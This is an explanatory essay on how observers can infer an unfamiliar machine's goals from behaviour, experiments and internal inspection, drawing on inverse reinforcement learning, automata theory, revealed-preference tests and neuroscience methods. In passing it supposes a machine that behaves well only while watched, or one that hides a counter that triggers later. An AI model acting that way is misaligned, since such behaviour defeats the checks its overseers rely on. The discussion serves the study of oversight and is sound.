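In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what happens if observers don't know the planner. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting confidently and might have a better one. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

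More generally, we can treat a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. One possible planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, so pairing it with any reward gives a compatible pair. Behaviour alone therefore never rules out any reward.

Suppose the vessel in the three-place harbour now behaves as if it is patrolling. It moves inward from the mouth and the middle, then goes back out when it reaches the pier. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three odd pairs that explain any policy. The versions for this vessel are given below, with rewards for actions rather than places.

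| Place | What the vessel does | Greedy pair | Anti-greedy pair | Indifferent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | Goes in | In 1, out 0 | In −1, out 0 | In 0, out 0 |
| Middle | Goes in | In 1, out 0 | In −1, out 0 | In 0, out 0 |
| Pier | Goes out | In 0, out 1 | In 0, out −1 | In 0, out 0 |

The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives a point for whatever the vessel does. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, so this vessel dislikes everything it does. The indifferent planner goes in, in and out regardless of the reward, so the vessel need not have a goal.

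The same trick works on sensible explanations. If the patrol could be the work of a competent guard, it could also be the work of a vessel that wants raiders to reach the pier but always picks the action that is worst for them.

Confusing the competent guard with the incompetent accomplice wouldn't make any of the harbour master's forecasts wrong, because the two do the same thing in every possible situation. The difference would matter if he wanted to bargain with the vessel, or if its owners repaired its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that try to serve people's preferences, where mistaking a preference for its opposite would be a disaster.

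They also assumed that observers already know the whole policy, including what the machine would do when a warship arrives. The harbour master has seen only part of the policy and has to predict the rest, which is harder because he doesn't know the planner. Suppose the vessel slows down every night. It may want to be quiet, or its camera may work badly in the dark. Both explanations fit every night so far, but if he puts floodlights on the pier, the vessel should stay slow if it wants to be quiet and speed up if the camera was the problem.

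### Preferring the simplest explanation

It's natural to reply that the odd pairs are contrived and that observers should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued that this doesn't help:

1. Running a planner on its reward gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
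2. A few lines of code turn the policy into the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent pair, so these are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. A pair that matches human judgements about what somebody wants, and where they go wrong, has to contain a lot of additional detail, so it is probably more complicated than the odd pairs.

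The last step is a conjecture about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported with evidence that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of this effect and whom it applies to.

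This step may fail for a machine. If the vessel's software is a short search routine plus a short reward function, the true pair could be as simple as any other. But the first three steps would still apply, so simplicity would not single out the true pair.

A preference for simplicity can still help with prediction. For the go program AlphaGo, the shortest description of the indifferent pair is "do whatever would win at go, and want nothing," which is shorter than a mechanical description of the program. An observer who chose this pair would still predict AlphaGo's moves correctly, despite being wrong about its goal.

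The argument also depends on the language in which observers write the programs. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Choosing a language because it makes the right answer short would assume the answer. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed amount to the length of any program, but that amount can be as large as you like. They therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the odd pairs take little code to build, and they admit that defining a reasonable language is an old unsolved problem.

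Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward doesn't either, because each odd pair already has one or the other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from the observations.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate tested mathematically whether an approximately correct assumption about the planner would give an approximately correct goal. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They regard 0.5 as a very large error.

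| What the observer gets wrong | Guarantee about the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How erratic the machine is ($\beta$) | No harm, however large the mistake |
| The discount rate, by any amount | None for errors below 0.5 |
| Where actions lead, by any amount | None for errors below 0.5 |
| The policy, by any amount | None for errors below 1 |

The loan from earlier gives 90 points and takes away 100 one step later, so it is worth nothing at a discount rate of 0.9. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.91 values it at minus 1. The true reward function could contain loans a million times larger, so a tiny mistake about the discount rate can produce an enormous mistake about the reward.

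Something similar happens if the observer is slightly wrong about the currents. Suppose a reward function gives 1,000 points whenever the current carries the vessel left and takes away 1,000 whenever the current carries it right. If both are equally likely, the points cancel out on average and don't affect what the vessel does. If the true chances are 51% and 49%, they add 20 points on average.

These are worst cases, and it would be odd for anyone to build a vessel with such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't among them. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the planner caused large errors, but better models reduced them. So the problem is probably less severe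 in practice than in the theorems. With an unfamiliar machine, though, observers have little basis for deciding which rewards are too odd to consider.

The more recent paper *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task. It shows that the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. But this result assumes that one reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. That assumption might not hold for a machine whose camera fails only in the dark.

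*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if observers assume the wrong planner, the calculation still yields a well-defined reward, which need not be the machine's own. Observers therefore get no warning of the mistake. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, the inferred reward can also include the effects of whatever the observers left out of their description. For example, if they don't know about a sandbank, they may conclude that the vessel dislikes that part of the harbour.

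Most of these methods also assume that the policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses agents that are still learning, whose early mistakes an observer could otherwise take for preferences. The harbour vessel might also still be learning.

### How people infer goals

People constantly infer each other's goals, usually without much trouble. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) studied how in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with a wall and three possible goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, a different group of 16 saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point.

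Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. Three used Bayes' rule to infer the dot's goal from its path, on the assumption that the dot takes roughly the most efficient route to its goal, with occasional mistakes. The fourth was a crude rule of thumb. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings.

| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
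| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whatever the dot last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model, but it missed some inferences that people made. When the wall had a gap and the dot went round the wall anyway, people thought the dot was less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached more quickly through the gap. They seemed to assume that a sensible dot would have taken the quicker route.

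The trade-off between planner and goal also appears here. Under the fixed-goal model, a detour could only be a mistake, so the model fitted the first experiment best with a very erratic planner ($\beta = 0.5$). The model with changing goals allowed the same detour to be a change of goal, and it fitted best with a steadier planner ($\beta = 2.0$).

These correlations measure agreement with people's opinions, not whether the opinions were correct. In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues told the viewers that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, that each was moving toward a goal, and that they could pass through gaps but not walls. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. The harbour master would have to supply all of this information himself. He also can't rely on his impression that the vessel has a purpose, because adults report that moving shapes seem purposeful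 even after experimenters tell them not to interpret the shapes that way.

### Charity toward a stranger

Philosophers have considered a harder version of the task, in which the interpreter starts with no knowledge of a stranger's language, beliefs or desires. Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each wrote a paper about it called *Radical Interpretation*. Both relied on a principle of charity. Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, because otherwise there is no way to begin. Lewis wanted the interpreter to attribute the beliefs and desires the stranger ought to have, given the life the stranger has led.

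Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Baker and colleagues make a modest version of it when they assume that agents move efficiently. What would justify observers in applying charity to an unfamiliar machine?

Davidson answered that a creature we couldn't interpret charitably wouldn't count as having beliefs. Even if he was right, the harbour master still wouldn't know whether the vessel is such a creature. Lewis's version is more useful between people, who have similar bodies and upbringings and so can ask what they would want in the other's place. Armstrong and Mindermann think people agree about each other's mistakes because they share such assumptions, but they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The harbour master has less in common with a machine than Americans and Indians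 have with each other.

The vessel's performance may give him better grounds. If it repeatedly reaches the same place by different routes, despite tides and traffic, its planner must be reasonably good at navigation. But a machine can navigate well and still be bad at, say, recognising ships. If it approaches a ferry, its skill at steering doesn't show whether the ferry was its goal or it mistook the ferry for something else.

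He could also use the assumption to predict a day of movements that he has set aside, and see whether it does better than expecting more of the same. This would test the planner and the goal together, so a success wouldn't show that either was right on its own, but it would be a good reason to trust the combination in similar conditions.

### Predicting without settling on a goal

If the combination is enough for good forecasts, observers may not need to know the goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this idea. Its algorithm learns to perform a task nearly as well as an expert, as judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is possible if the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as distance from the pier and time spent moving, because any policy with the same average features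 then earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are.

The approach can also work in new places. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have used inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar driving environments. But those engineers knew what human drivers are like and what roads are for.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the limits of this kind of prediction under assumptions that strongly favour the observer. The observer knows what the machine is trying to maximise, and the machine chooses optimally and correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where it was watched. But the observer doesn't know the machine's world model, meaning its picture of how causes lead to effects.

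In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and its success also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The observer wants to know what it will choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular value. Two world models agree perfectly with all the existing data, but they imply different success rates for these patients:

| | Existing patients | New patients, world model 1 | New patients, world model 2 |
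|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The system gives treatment B to existing patients. It will give new patients treatment B if it has world model 1 and treatment A if it has world model 2, and no amount of data on existing patients would reveal which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues derived a formula for when an observer can rule out a decision in a new setting. Ruling one out is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old data. For example, if most existing patients had the same blood pressure as the new ones, the observer has seen nearly all the relevant cases. But if the machine knows that something has changed and nobody has specified how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

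Prediction is harder when the observer doesn't know the machine's goal. If the real goal is closely related to the one the observer has in mind, the observer can still use past behaviour to rule out some responses for certain, though fewer than if the goal were known. If the two goals could be related in any way, past behaviour can't rule out any response for certain in a new setting. The observer can still think some responses more likely than others, but those odds will come largely from assumptions about the machine.

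After watching the vessel respond to forty tankers, he could probably predict its response to the next one without knowing the vessel's purpose, assuming it isn't behaving well only because someone is watching. Those forty responses are also good evidence of how it will respond to the warship if it can't distinguish a warship from a tanker, but they are almost no evidence if it has been waiting for a warship.

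## What do experiments on the machine add?

The harbour master could find out how the vessel responds to a warship without waiting for one to arrive. He could ask the navy to send one, or tow in a barge disguised as one. A probe is a change that observers make to a machine's surroundings to see how it responds.

A good probe creates a situation in which rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. After the vessel's fourth day in the harbour, the chance that it was waiting to attack a ship was about 6%. Suppose a tug pulls a decoy tanker past it, far enough from the fuel pier that a guard would have no reason to react. An attacker might approach the decoy only half the time, because it may be waiting for a different ship, and a guard or a mapper perhaps one time in twenty. If the vessel approaches, the chance that it is an attacker rises to about 40%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about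 3%. Three days of watching had moved the same figure by only half a percentage point. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

The obvious drawback is that the vessel might blow up the tug.

### What a sealed machine can hide

The mathematician Edward Moore asked in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input can change the machine's state, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any finite set of experiments on such a machine, a different machine would have given the same results. This is true even if the experimenter has many copies of the machine.

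To see why, suppose the longest experiment lasted forty steps. Someone could build a second machine that counts its steps, behaves like the first for forty, and then does something else. Likewise, if the vessel has let forty tankers pass, the harbour master can't rule out that it is counting them and will attack the forty-first. Some naval mines in the Second World War had ship counters, which let a set number of vessels pass before the mine would explode.

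The theorem doesn't apply if observers know a limit on the number of internal states. A machine with ten states can't count to forty, because if it gets the same input at every step, it must return to an earlier state within ten steps and then repeat itself. More generally, if two machines have at most $n$ states each and behave differently at all, some sequence of at most $2n-1$ inputs will show the difference. Observers who can return the machine to its starting state could therefore learn its whole policy by trying every sequence of that length.

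This is rarely practical. With ten states and three possible inputs, there are $3^{19}$ sequences to try, or about 1.2 billion. A real computer has far more than ten states. One kilobyte of memory can be in $2^{8192}$ states, a number with 2,467 digits. Moore also showed that there is no general shortcut, because some machines work like a combination lock and do nothing unusual until they receive one particular sequence.

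### Learning the policy with a teacher's help

Trying every sequence is wasteful unless the machine is a combination lock. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives a much faster method for a learner who has a teacher. The learner can ask two kinds of question, described in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. In a membership query, the learner asks for the machine's yes-or-no output after one sequence of inputs. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the model and the machine give different outputs.

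Suppose the vessel has a lamp that responds to blasts of a horn. The lamp is on at first and goes off after one blast, and it is still off after two. The simplest model has two states, "on" and "off for good". The harbour master proposes it, and the teacher replies that the lamp comes back on after three blasts. So one blast and two blasts can't have left the vessel in the same state, even though the lamp was off both times. He adds a column to his records to separate them:

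| Blasts so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more blast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On |
| 3 | On | Off |

The rows for zero and three blasts are the same, so he treats them as one state. The resulting model has three states in a cycle, and the teacher confirms it. Each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed, so the learner can propose at most $n-1$ wrong models of a machine with $n$ states. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, the total number of queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the counterexamples, so it grows far more slowly than the number of sequences.

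A teacher is hard to find, because only someone who already knows how the vessel works could answer an equivalence query. The harbour master can answer membership queries himself by sounding the horn, but according to the Warsaw notes, those are never enough on their own, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers.

He could test his model in randomly chosen situations instead, an approach that Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares with equivalence queries. If the model were wrong in at least 1% of situations, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that the model is usually right, as long as situations keep coming up as often as they did in the tests. But a random test will almost never find a lock's combination, and if one arrival in ten thousand is a warship, 300 random arrivals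 probably won't include one.

The basic algorithm also needs the machine to be reset before each query. Later algorithms avoid this by using a sequence of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in, but that doesn't help if one of the inputs destroys the vessel.

### Offering the machine choices

With the methods so far, observers look for the machine's policy, not its goal. If the machine has a goal, they may be able to find it with fewer experiments and then predict behaviour they never tested.

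In the three-place harbour, observers couldn't tell by watching whether the vessel was seeking the pier or avoiding the mouth. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that observers can remove this kind of ambiguity if they can choose the environment. They still can't detect whether the machine's rewards have been rescaled or had a constant added, but neither change affects behaviour in this setting. Any other ambiguity remains because no experiment has yet given the machine a choice that would resolve it.

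Amin and Singh first imagined experimenters who can make any action lead anywhere. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the places and let the machine choose between the two in each pair. Keep the winners, pair them up again, and continue until one place is left. This is the place with the highest reward. Find the place with the lowest reward in the same way.
2. For every other place $s$, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst place with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjust $\alpha$ until the machine is indifferent. The reward is then $R(s) = \alpha R_{\text{worst}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{best}}$.

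In the small harbour, the choice that reveals the vessel's goal is between staying in the middle and taking a gamble with equal chances of ending at the pier or at the mouth. A vessel whose only goal is to be at the pier takes the gamble, because staying in the middle does nothing to achieve that goal, while a vessel whose only goal is to avoid the mouth stays where it is.

One experiment can test many places at once, so the number needed grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of places and $\epsilon$ is the error observers will accept. About two dozen experiments would be enough for a hundred places and an error of one part in a thousand.

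Nobody can rearrange a real harbour this freely, though the harbour master could lay booms. Amin and Singh simulated a similar restriction with a ten-by-ten maze in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward.

| How the experimenter chose mazes | Error |
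|---|---|
| The best result from a single maze | Over 5 |
| 25 mazes, the better of two random methods | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible | 0.27 |

Choosing the mazes carefully clearly helped, but even randomly chosen mazes were far better than studying one maze.

No experiment can exclude a constant reward, and Amin and Singh reasonably set this case aside. Their assumption that the machine acts optimally matters more, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies if observers don't know the planner. A machine that competently seeks the pier would make the same choices in every maze as one that hates the pier but always picks the worst action by its own reward. Inferring goals from experiments also requires that the machine know where its actions now lead. If the vessel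 runs into a new boom, it may want to reach what is behind the boom, or it may be using an old chart.

### Disturbing what it seems to hold steady

William Powers, who brought control engineering into psychology, proposed a test that doesn't require the machine to be optimal. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) he argued that living things act in order to keep certain perceived quantities near a preferred value, as a driver keeps a car in its lane. His test for the controlled variable looks for those quantities:

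1. Guess a quantity that the machine might be holding steady.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that quantity if nothing were controlling it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the actual change.
4. If the change is about as large as predicted, drop the guess. If it is much smaller, find out what the machine did to oppose the disturbance.
5. Check that the machine can sense the quantity. If observers block the sensor, the disturbance should have its full effect.

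Powers illustrated the test with a game. One player arranges four coins on a table to satisfy a secret condition, such as lying in a straight line. The other player moves a coin, and the first player corrects the move only if it breaks the condition. The second player can usually work out the condition eventually, but the first few guesses are often wrong. For example, someone who has seen the coins only in an evenly spaced row might think that the spacing matters.

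Suppose the harbour vessel stays fifty metres from the pier, and a tug pushes it hard enough to move a drifting hull thirty metres. The vessel moves two metres and comes back. It is controlling something, which might be its distance from the pier, its satellite position or the depth of water beneath it. A second push would not help, since it would disturb all three. The harbour master needs a disturbance that affects only one of them. If the pier ends in a floating pontoon, he could tow the pontoon thirty metres along the quay. The vessel will follow if it is controlling its distance from the pontoon, and otherwise stay where it is.

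The second step requires some physics. A marble in a bowl also returns to where it was after a push, but observers can predict this without assuming any control if they include the bowl's shape in the calculation. For a floating hull, the calculation is fairly easy and requires no knowledge of the software.

The test improves on Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of purpose as feedback because it can identify which quantity the feedback controls, but it doesn't show why the machine controls that quantity. Powers thought that people control some things as a means of controlling others, and the vessel may be keeping its distance from the pier only because that is a good place to wait. Observers can look for a further goal by setting up a conflict, such as by sending a dinghy toward the pier. If the vessel leaves its usual distance to intercept the dinghy, keeping that distance was less important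 to the vessel than stopping the dinghy.

A machine waiting to attack a tanker might not be holding anything steady that relates to tankers, in which case the test would reveal only how it waits.

### Testing an adversary's radar

Afriat's test checks whether any utility function fits a set of choices. It doesn't require the machine to hold anything steady. Afriat devised it for shoppers, who buy different things as prices change from week to week.

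*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies Afriat's theorem to an adversary's cognitive radar, which adjusts its signals to suit whatever it is tracking. Observers fly a drone in front of the radar to find out whether it is maximising something. The drone's manoeuvres (the probes) correspond to prices in the theorem, and the radar's settings (the responses) correspond to purchases.

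Each probe $\alpha_k$ is a list of numbers saying how strongly the drone manoeuvres in each component of its motion. Each response $\beta_k$ says how precisely the radar measures each component. More precision is better for the radar, but it takes power and can make the radar easier to detect. Krishnamurthy represents the limit on tracking precision as a budget:

$$\alpha_k \cdot \beta \le 1$$

The left side is the sum of the component-by-component products of the two lists. The radar maximises a utility function $U$ if each $\beta_k$ has the highest $U$ of all the settings within the budget. The theorem assumes that $U$ is monotone, meaning that more precision in any component always increases $U$. Without this assumption, every response would pass the test, because a constant utility function fits them all.

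Afriat proved that some monotone utility function fits all the responses exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that, for every pair of observations $k$ and $s$,

$$\phi_s - \phi_k - \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k) \le 0$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of response $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is roughly how much utility a slightly bigger budget would have added. The term $\alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k)$ is how much more of the budget response $s$ would have used than the response the radar chose. A computer can quickly check whether suitable numbers exist.

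Two probes are enough to see how this works. With the probe (0.5, 1), a unit of the first component uses less of the radar's budget than a unit of the second, and the probe (1, 0.5) does the reverse. The table compares two radars.

| Radar | Probe | Response | Cost of that response | Cost of its response to the other probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| A | (1, 0.5) | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
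| B | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

Radar A puts its whole budget into whichever component uses less of it per unit. Each time, the response it chose the other time would have been over budget, so the two choices don't conflict. Setting both $\phi$s to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 makes the left side of each inequality −1, so some utility function fits the radar's responses.

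Radar B spends its whole budget on whichever component is expensive. At the first probe it chose (0, 1) when (1, 0) would have cost half as much, which means that it must prefer (0, 1). At the second probe it did the opposite. The two inequalities are

$$\phi_2 - \phi_1 + 0.5\lambda_1 \le 0 \qquad\qquad \phi_1 - \phi_2 + 0.5\lambda_2 \le 0$$

Adding them gives $0.5(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2) \le 0$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive. No monotone utility function fits radar B.

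Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A radar that picked a random point along each budget line would pass these two probes eight times out of nine. More probes would catch random behaviour, but some machines without a goal would still pass. For example, a simple device that always split its budget equally between the two components would pass any number of probes, because a radar maximising the product of the components would respond the same way.

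### A set of goals and what it predicts

Passing the test gives observers a set of utility functions. Any $\phi$s and $\lambda$s that satisfy the inequalities produce one:

$$\hat{U}(\beta) = \min_k \{\phi_k + \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\beta - \beta_k)\}$$

This set is large for radar A, which may value both components equally or value one up to twice as much as the other. The data aren't enough to tell whether it prefers (2, 0) or (0, 2), since it never had the chance to choose between them. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends working with the whole set and predicting, for a new probe, every response that is consistent with the earlier responses.

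How useful this is depends on the new probe. If the next probe is (0.5, 2), radar A must choose (2, 0) again, because that response is still within the budget and every other option was available the first time. If the next probe is (0.5, 0.5), any response that uses up the budget is possible. So observers can predict well when the new situation takes options away from the machine, but they may learn nothing when it adds options. This is a problem for the harbour master, because a warship would give the vessel something new to attack.

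Real measurements also contain errors, and a single error can make a consistent radar look inconsistent. Krishnamurthy's solution is to find the smallest allowance $T$ that would let the inequalities hold:

$$\phi_s - \phi_k - \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\bar\beta_s - \bar\beta_k) - \lambda_k T \le 0$$

Here $\bar\beta_k$ is the measured response. Observers then calculate how often measurement errors alone would require an allowance that large. Radar B needs an allowance of 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would require this allowance less than once in 500 trials, so the radar is almost certainly not maximising a monotone utility. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they would require it about half the time, and the result would be uninformative. The method keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a maximiser below whatever level the observers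 choose, but they have to know how large the errors tend to be.

How often the test makes the opposite mistake, accepting a radar that isn't maximising anything, depends heavily on the probes. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2020), Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues simulated a radar dividing its time between three drones over twenty periods. With randomly chosen probes and a measurement error of 0.1, the test accepted essentially every radar whose preferences changed at random. They then improved the probes over 200 rounds. In each round, they shifted all the probes slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compared the error rates, and moved toward the better set. The share of these radars wrongly accepted fell from 100% to about 20%, with the test set to reject at most 5% of real maximisers.

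Another simulation, without measurement errors, used fifty random probes to test radars with three different utility functions. All three passed, while radars responding at random failed with high probability. When a radar maximised the sum of the two components, the recovered function also had the right shape.

These results are encouraging, but the simulations did not require anyone to work out what kind of machine a radar is. The optimised probes were also tuned to detect one kind of aimless radar, and an unfamiliar machine with no aim could behave in a more orderly way than that radar.

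### What observers still have to know

Afriat's theorem doesn't require a model of the machine's mechanism. It applies equally to a shopper, a radar and a machine of unknown origin, so it is unusually well suited to an unfamiliar design. It does require the constraint on the machine's choices. Krishnamurthy notes that observers must know how much of the budget each option uses relative to the others, but not the size of the budget, since multiplying it by a constant changes nothing.

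A mistake about how much effort each component takes can reverse the verdict. Suppose the manoeuvres that observers think make the first component easier to provide actually make it harder, and vice versa. Then radar B was choosing the easier component all along and is consistent, while radar A is inconsistent. Observers could not detect the error from the probes or the responses.

Physics can sometimes supply the constraint. Whatever software the harbour vessel runs, it has a top speed and only 24 hours in a day. The harbour master could lay booms so that a trip to the pier takes an hour and a trip to the harbour mouth takes half an hour, swap these times the next day, and count the trips to each place. The travel times would be the probes, and the trips would be the responses. The design is the same as in the radar experiment, except that the limit is on hours instead of precision.

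He would still be assuming that the vessel always wants more trips. A guard that inspects the pier four times a day and then rests gains nothing from a fifth inspection. Its goal is clear, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it doesn't use its whole budget. He also has to know everything the vessel can vary. If it spends part of the day listening to underwater traffic, the time available for trips will change for reasons he can't see. Similarly, an adversary's radar may look irrational because it is also tracking an aircraft the observers don't know about.

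Every method here also assumes that the machine stays the same between probes. A machine that learns from the first decoy tanker may ignore the second, and the two responses could look like a contradiction or a change of goal. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave out the case in which the radar detects the probing and gives misleading responses.

Moore's bound on the number of internal states and Amin and Singh's assumption of an optimal planner are harder to justify for an unfamiliar design. Experiments from the outside can't establish the bound, because a machine with a hidden counter can behave like one with fewer states until the count runs out. Observers would have to infer the bound from other evidence, such as the size of the machine's internal memory.

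## What does taking an unfamiliar machine apart reveal?

If the navy can disable the harbour vessel without setting it off, engineers can open it, measure its memory, trace its wiring and copy its software. They would then have white-box access, meaning they could see its internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Observers with black-box access see only the inputs and outputs. Dismantling the vessel stops whatever it was going to do, so the main benefit is predicting what others of its type will do, or what this one would do if somebody switched it back on.

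### Simple machines that look complicated

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes imaginary carts with very little inside them. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, the wheel farther from a lamp spins faster, so the cart turns toward the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Someone watching might call the cart aggressive. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart turns away from the lamp and looks frightened.

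Braitenberg called the lesson the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention." *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator of the carts, explains that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than inventing a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his related remark that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

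This is a good argument for opening the machine. Anyone who looked inside the cart would see two wires and could work out how it would behave between two lamps or with one sensor covered. It's less obvious that looking inside helps when there are thousands of wires.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had already dissolved the casing in sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it can start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

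Jonas and Kording analysed the chip using standard methods from neuroscience. They could check the results because engineers know how the chip is organised. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, using modules such as registers (which hold numbers) and adders.

| Method | What it produced | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store a state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
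| Disabling one transistor at a time | Some transistors that only one game needed | They do simple jobs that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The transistors examined did not directly control brightness |
| Looking for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs seemed almost independent, but the whole group was not | The pattern resembled a brain's, although the chip's interactions are far simpler |
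| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms similar to brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's activity | Some real links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall* |
| Summarising all the transistors with six signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The matches didn't explain how the chip processes information |

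The disabling experiment is the easiest to misread. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two for 200, one for 186, and none for 1,565. A transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* isn't necessarily specific to that game, because the other two may not use its circuit while starting up.

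Complete data didn't reveal the organisation partly because the experiment covered only the first few seconds of three games. Jonas and Kording also thought a better theory was the most obvious thing that would have helped, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Someone examining a machine with an unknown design principle lacks this kind of knowledge, which an electrical engineer has before opening the chip.

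It may still be possible to understand the chip from the inside. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods for the poor results, and expected better ones from experiments that isolate one computation at a time, for example by controlling exactly which instructions the chip runs.

Even someone who understood the chip's organisation perfectly could not tell from it which game the chip was playing, because the games are in the memory it reads from. The same is true of the processor in the harbour vessel, so engineers who want to know the vessel's goal should probably study its stored software and data.

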